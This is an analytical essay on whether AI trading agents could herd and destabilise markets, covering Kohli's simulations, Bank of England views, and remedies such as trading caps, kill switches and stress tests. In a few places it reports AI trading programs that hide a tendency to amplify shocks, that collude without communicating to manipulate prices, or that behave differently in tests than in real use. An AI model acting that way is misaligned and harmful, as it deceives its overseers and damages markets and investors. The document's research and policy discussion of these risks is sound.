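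Explanations varied far more than one would expect from such similar models. A customer's most recent repayment status was the most important input in 34% of the credit models and the least important in another 34%. Some of this instability may come from the researchers' method of estimating importance, which is approximate. Still, it suggests that a supervisor who compared firms' explanations could think the models were diverse when their predictions were much the same. Logistic regression, a much simpler technique, was about as accurate on the credit data and gave stable explanations. For that task at least, Gensler and Bailey were wrong to suppose that an explainable model would be useless.

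### Programs with fixed goals

Three years before Gensler and Bailey's paper, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) warned in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* that AI could help individual firms manage risk while destabilising the system. They developed the argument in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022). A machine can learn from a bank's frauds and loan defaults because many are similar and the bank can tell a good result from a bad one, but financial crises are rare and each is different. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) also warn of misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, and expect AI to spread "by stealth" even if the authorities prefer caution.

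A program whose fixed goal is to limit one bank's losses has the same weakness as portfolio insurance if it sells assets as they fall. Portfolio insurance backfired in 1987 because many investors used it at once. Banks rescued LTCM in 1998 because a disorderly collapse threatened them all. If a program were trained on calmer years and its goal covered only its own bank's losses over the next few days, neither its training nor its goal would lead it to consider such a rescue. People could change the goal, but perhaps not quickly enough once a crisis had begun.

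Hall's second imaginary program, Flo, could cause harm even if no other program resembled it. It makes money by predicting other traders' orders rather than the value of assets. If it learned that turbulent markets were the most profitable, it might amplify a shock on purpose, and this tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days. Human traders can have the same incentive, which is one reason for laws against market abuse. Hall suggests training such programs on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they follow the rules or merely avoid getting caught.

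### Policy tools

Universität Hamburg (2021) summarises the remedies in Gensler and Bailey's paper. Firms would map their dependence on outside data, maintain their models properly and hold larger financial buffers. Supervisors would run stress tests, compare many firms at once and look for common suppliers. They would also give firms several ways to satisfy a rule, so that compliance does not make them alike, an approach called "regulatory diversity". According to Axios, Gensler considered all these remedies together "insufficient to the task".

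Buffers reduce forced selling but not the correlation between traders. Regulatory diversity reduces only the correlation that regulation causes. Mapping suppliers would reveal some shared dependence, but the Bank of England experiment suggests that supervisors should also compare how the models behave. Supervisors could give different firms' models the same imaginary crisis and see how many sell. Hall similarly wants stress tests to examine how trading programs react, as well as whether the firms survive.

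He also wants every trading program to have strict loss limits and a kill switch, although he acknowledges that similar stop-loss rules can make traders act together. A regulator that required identical limits at every firm would make the firms' trades more correlated in a falling market, even if their models were quite different.

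## Do AI traders herd, and what could contain them?

In late 2026 most financial firms used AI agents, but very few let them decide what to buy or sell. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly.

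The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published with the Financial Conduct Authority in October, gives newer figures. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% gave agents broad autonomy, or roughly two of the approximately 100 firms that answered in full. All the firms reported on their own use.

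Fewer than a tenth of those asked expected agents to execute trades within the next year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades on its own. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders expected this to last, though they have an obvious interest in that outcome.

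Traders can herd even when people approve every trade, since those people may take their advice from the same few models. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth. Private investors are further along in turning to AI for advice. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions.

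### Copying others and reacting alike

Traders can herd by copying one another or by reacting alike to the same signal. Language models seem less prone to copying than to reacting alike. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested for copying by having language models play a laboratory game that researchers had first used with people. Each player receives a private, imperfect clue about what an asset is worth, sees how earlier players traded, then decides whether to trade. A player who ignores the clue and follows the others is herding.

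The models relied mostly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than people had. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow the crowd where that was the profitable choice. The game gives every player a different clue, so it cannot show what happens when thousands of agents use the same model to read the same news.

Evidence on that second kind of herding is less reassuring. Kohli cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. They also found that language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. Agents that forecast this way would tend to buy after rises and sell after falls, even without observing other traders.

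Agents may also learn to coordinate. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices, because each kept responding to the others' trades. Gensler and Bailey feared this kind of algorithmic coordination.

Project Logos is meant to study language models in a market that their own trades affect. The Bank of England is running it with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and the researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden described the project in June without giving results.

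### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli, an independent researcher, published the most detailed of these simulations in October 2026. It separates how many clients rely on the same model from how automatically their agents act, two things that usually come together. The agents follow simple rules and are not language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their opinions to match measurements of actual language models.

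The simulated market has 20 large American shares, with returns drawn from 1990 to 2022. Every client has an agent that forms a view of each share, chooses a portfolio and checks its risk daily. Half the agents follow a volatility target. If a client's target is 12% a year and measured volatility rises to 24%, the agent halves the client's holdings. Three in ten follow a drawdown rule, which halves holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves. The agents' orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next day's risk checks.

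Kohli first calculates how alike the agents' views are. The average correlation between two clients' views is

r = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H].

Here h is the share of variation in views that comes from the client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. c is the share of the rest that is common to all models, which he sets at 0.48. H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66 and the correlation r about 0.49. A very large crowd with that correlation varies as much as 1/r independent investors, or about two. If every client had a different provider, the figure would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

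Kohli finds that crashes got worse as the agents managed more of the market, but not as they became more concentrated. The measure is the five-day fall in the share index caused by the agents' own trading, at the level exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. This extreme loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Among agents that acted strongly on their views and managed 5% of the market, it was 2.05% when views were independent and 1.44% when everyone used one provider.

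Kohli's explanation is that agents usually pay for one share by selling another. Similar views therefore crowd clients into the same shares without making them sell the whole market. For the index to fall, many agents must cut their total holdings at once, which the risk rules make them do.

The result depends on the views Kohli gave the agents, which are mostly about which shares will do better than others. Concentration mattered a great deal when Kohli made one provider's models wrongly pessimistic for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. If all providers made the same error, the fall was about 1.2% however the clients were divided. The model suggests that a shared error about the market's direction is more harmful to the market as a whole than a shared opinion about individual shares, which is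 fairly harmless, so it does not refute Gensler and Bailey.

The claim that concentration drives crowding in individual shares has weaker support. Price distortions between shares grew when agents acted more strongly on their views, and making advice more personal reduced them by 10% to 15%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the distortions by about 5% (±3) among agents that acted strongly on their views, and had no clear effect among the others. The effect is probably small because different providers' models agree so much.

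To isolate the effect of automation, Kohli gave a traditional robo-adviser the same views as the AI agents. The robo-adviser reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates, while the agents checked risk daily and traded immediately. The agents' extreme loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times the robo-adviser's. This estimate is rough because Kohli ran only three simulations for each setting. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the robo-adviser's slower reviews from the effect of its clients acting on different days.

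The danger was greatest in fast crashes. Kohli replayed the returns of early 2020, when the simulated index fell 39.7%, and found that agents holding 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by almost nine percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, which left the low point slightly higher.

### Which measures reduced the losses

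Kohli then tried several remedies on identical simulated markets, with agents managing 5% of the total. The table shows how much each remedy changed the extreme index loss, with 95% margins of error.

| Measure | Change in extreme loss | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | Uniformity of views |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) | Uniformity of views |
| Heavy random noise in views | +12% (±4) | Uniformity of views |
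| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | Coupling |
| Cap on agents' trading when it is heavy | −35% (±4) | Coupling |
| Varied settings for risk rules | −52% (±6) | Uniformity of rules |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) | Both |

Kohli concludes that regulators should "decorrelate" the automation and leave the models alone. But uniformity mattered as well as coupling. Of the three measures that worked, the one with the largest effect at these settings gave agents different volatility targets, loss thresholds and memories of past volatility. The harmful uniformity was in the agents' risk rules, as it was among the portfolio insurers of 1987.

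The best remedy also depends on which rule the agents follow. When they all followed a volatility target, varying the settings cut the extreme loss by 65%, and slower trading cut it by 19%. Trading more slowly did not change the volatility signal they were all watching. When they all followed the drawdown rule, slower trading cut the loss by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reached their loss thresholds at different times.

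The combined remedy reduced the extreme loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, at no measurable cost to clients. But all of these simulated markets have features that make them calmer than real ones. The clients do not borrow, so no lender can force them to sell. The simulations advance one day at a time, so nothing as fast as the Flash Crash can occur. In most runs, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which keeps a cascade from growing out of control. When Kohli made price moves proportional to sales and gave every agent a risk rule, the extreme loss rose from about 3% to more than 10% as the agents' share of the market grew from 5% to 20%.

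### What central banks concluded

Officials' warnings grew sharper during 2026, although their view of the present danger changed little. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reports that Jonathan Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, and named herding as something to watch. The committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden disagreed in a letter to the committee's members and described planned tests for herding.

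In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The warning is compatible with the earlier testimony, which described how firms were using AI at the time. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, on which Hall sits, still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

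The committee is largely concerned about coupling. According to Business Quarter, it thinks agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. Breeden puts more weight on agents responding alike to the same triggers and on their objectives drifting from what people wanted. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The summary treats AI mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk, and Breeden also called cyberattacks her most immediate concern.

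The European Central Bank's November research, which emphasised the role of suppliers, found that a common technology could expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Regulators who share this concern would want firms to have alternative suppliers. Kohli's remedies for synchronised selling would not help if a supplier's system failed.

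### Circuit breakers and kill switches for agents

Breeden asks whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would loosen coupling by giving people time to act.

Existing halts may come too late. Kohli's market had one that applied when the index fell 7% in a day, but the agents did most of their damage in smaller falls. Kohli's cap is triggered by the agents' total trading instead of the price. Once their trading in a share reaches 20% of its normal daily volume, the cap limits them to 10%. On its own, the cap restricted trading on about 15% of days, which would be hard to defend as an emergency measure. Combined with slower trading and varied risk rules, it was needed on fewer than 1% of days.

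Such a cap requires someone to know how much the agents are trading in total. Kohli proposes that advice platforms add up their clients' trades in encrypted form, with random noise, so that a supervisor sees only the total. In the simulation, with a million clients or more, this worked as well as exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many ordinary days. A real version would also have to distinguish agents' orders from others, and the Bank's committee has noted that firms still need ways to establish which system started a transaction and for whom.

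A market-wide kill switch for AI agents is riskier than a cap. It would remove buyers along with sellers, as firms' own precautions did in the Flash Crash, and the harm would grow as agents supplied more of the market's liquidity. It is also better suited to faulty models than sound ones, because there is no fault to detect when agents are all selling to comply with their risk rules.

### Public goals in agents' objectives

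Breeden also suggests that agents' objectives could include public policy goals. This is appealing because an agent that protects only its own client can harm the market even when it works as designed. Hansen and Lee's experiment is somewhat encouraging, because changing the language models' instructions changed whether they herded.

But an agent usually can't see what others hold or are about to sell, so it may not know when its sale would be harmful. It would also have to decide how much of a client's money to risk for the sake of everyone else, and a client who lost money as a result would have reason to complain. Breeden herself cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which would make it hard to confirm that an agent had adopted the goal.

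How uniformly the agents behave depends on how regulators write the goal. If every agent were told to stop selling after a 5% fall, they might all rush to sell at 4%. Requiring firms to vary their agents' risk limits would reduce uniformity, and requiring them to spread large sales over several days would loosen coupling. These rules would serve the same purpose as the goal while relying less on the agents' judgement. Each client would still have a risk limit, but some would sell later than others and might get a worse price.

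### Stress tests with simulated agents

Simulated stress tests could show supervisors whether tight coupling or uniformity needs attention, though the tests would not reduce either by themselves. The Bank already runs exercises over several rounds, in which firms say how they would respond to a crisis and then learn how the others responded. Breeden wants AI to transform this work, possibly through a "digital twin" of the financial system. Supervisors could test the actual AI agents many times instead of asking managers to predict their own behaviour.

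Ordinary market statistics are a poor way to detect the risk from AI traders. In Kohli's model, agents managing 15% of the market raised the market index's annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, so a supervisor who watched volatility would have missed them. Kohli also compared possible warning signs across 240 simulated economies. An indicator based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later extreme losses, while the concentration of providers explained none of it. These results favour monitoring agents' behaviour over provider concentration, at least for market-wide selling, but Kohli tested the indicator only in economies built on the same basic model.

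The same problem affects any simulated stress test, because its designers must decide how prices respond to sales and who will buy. Kohli's market, for example, has no professional traders who might buy at a discount or sell ahead of the agents. A supervisor could vary these assumptions and see which agents cause trouble in most versions, which is a more modest aim than forecasting a crash. The supervisor would need to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed its model, since one update could alter the behaviour of agents at many firms on the same day.
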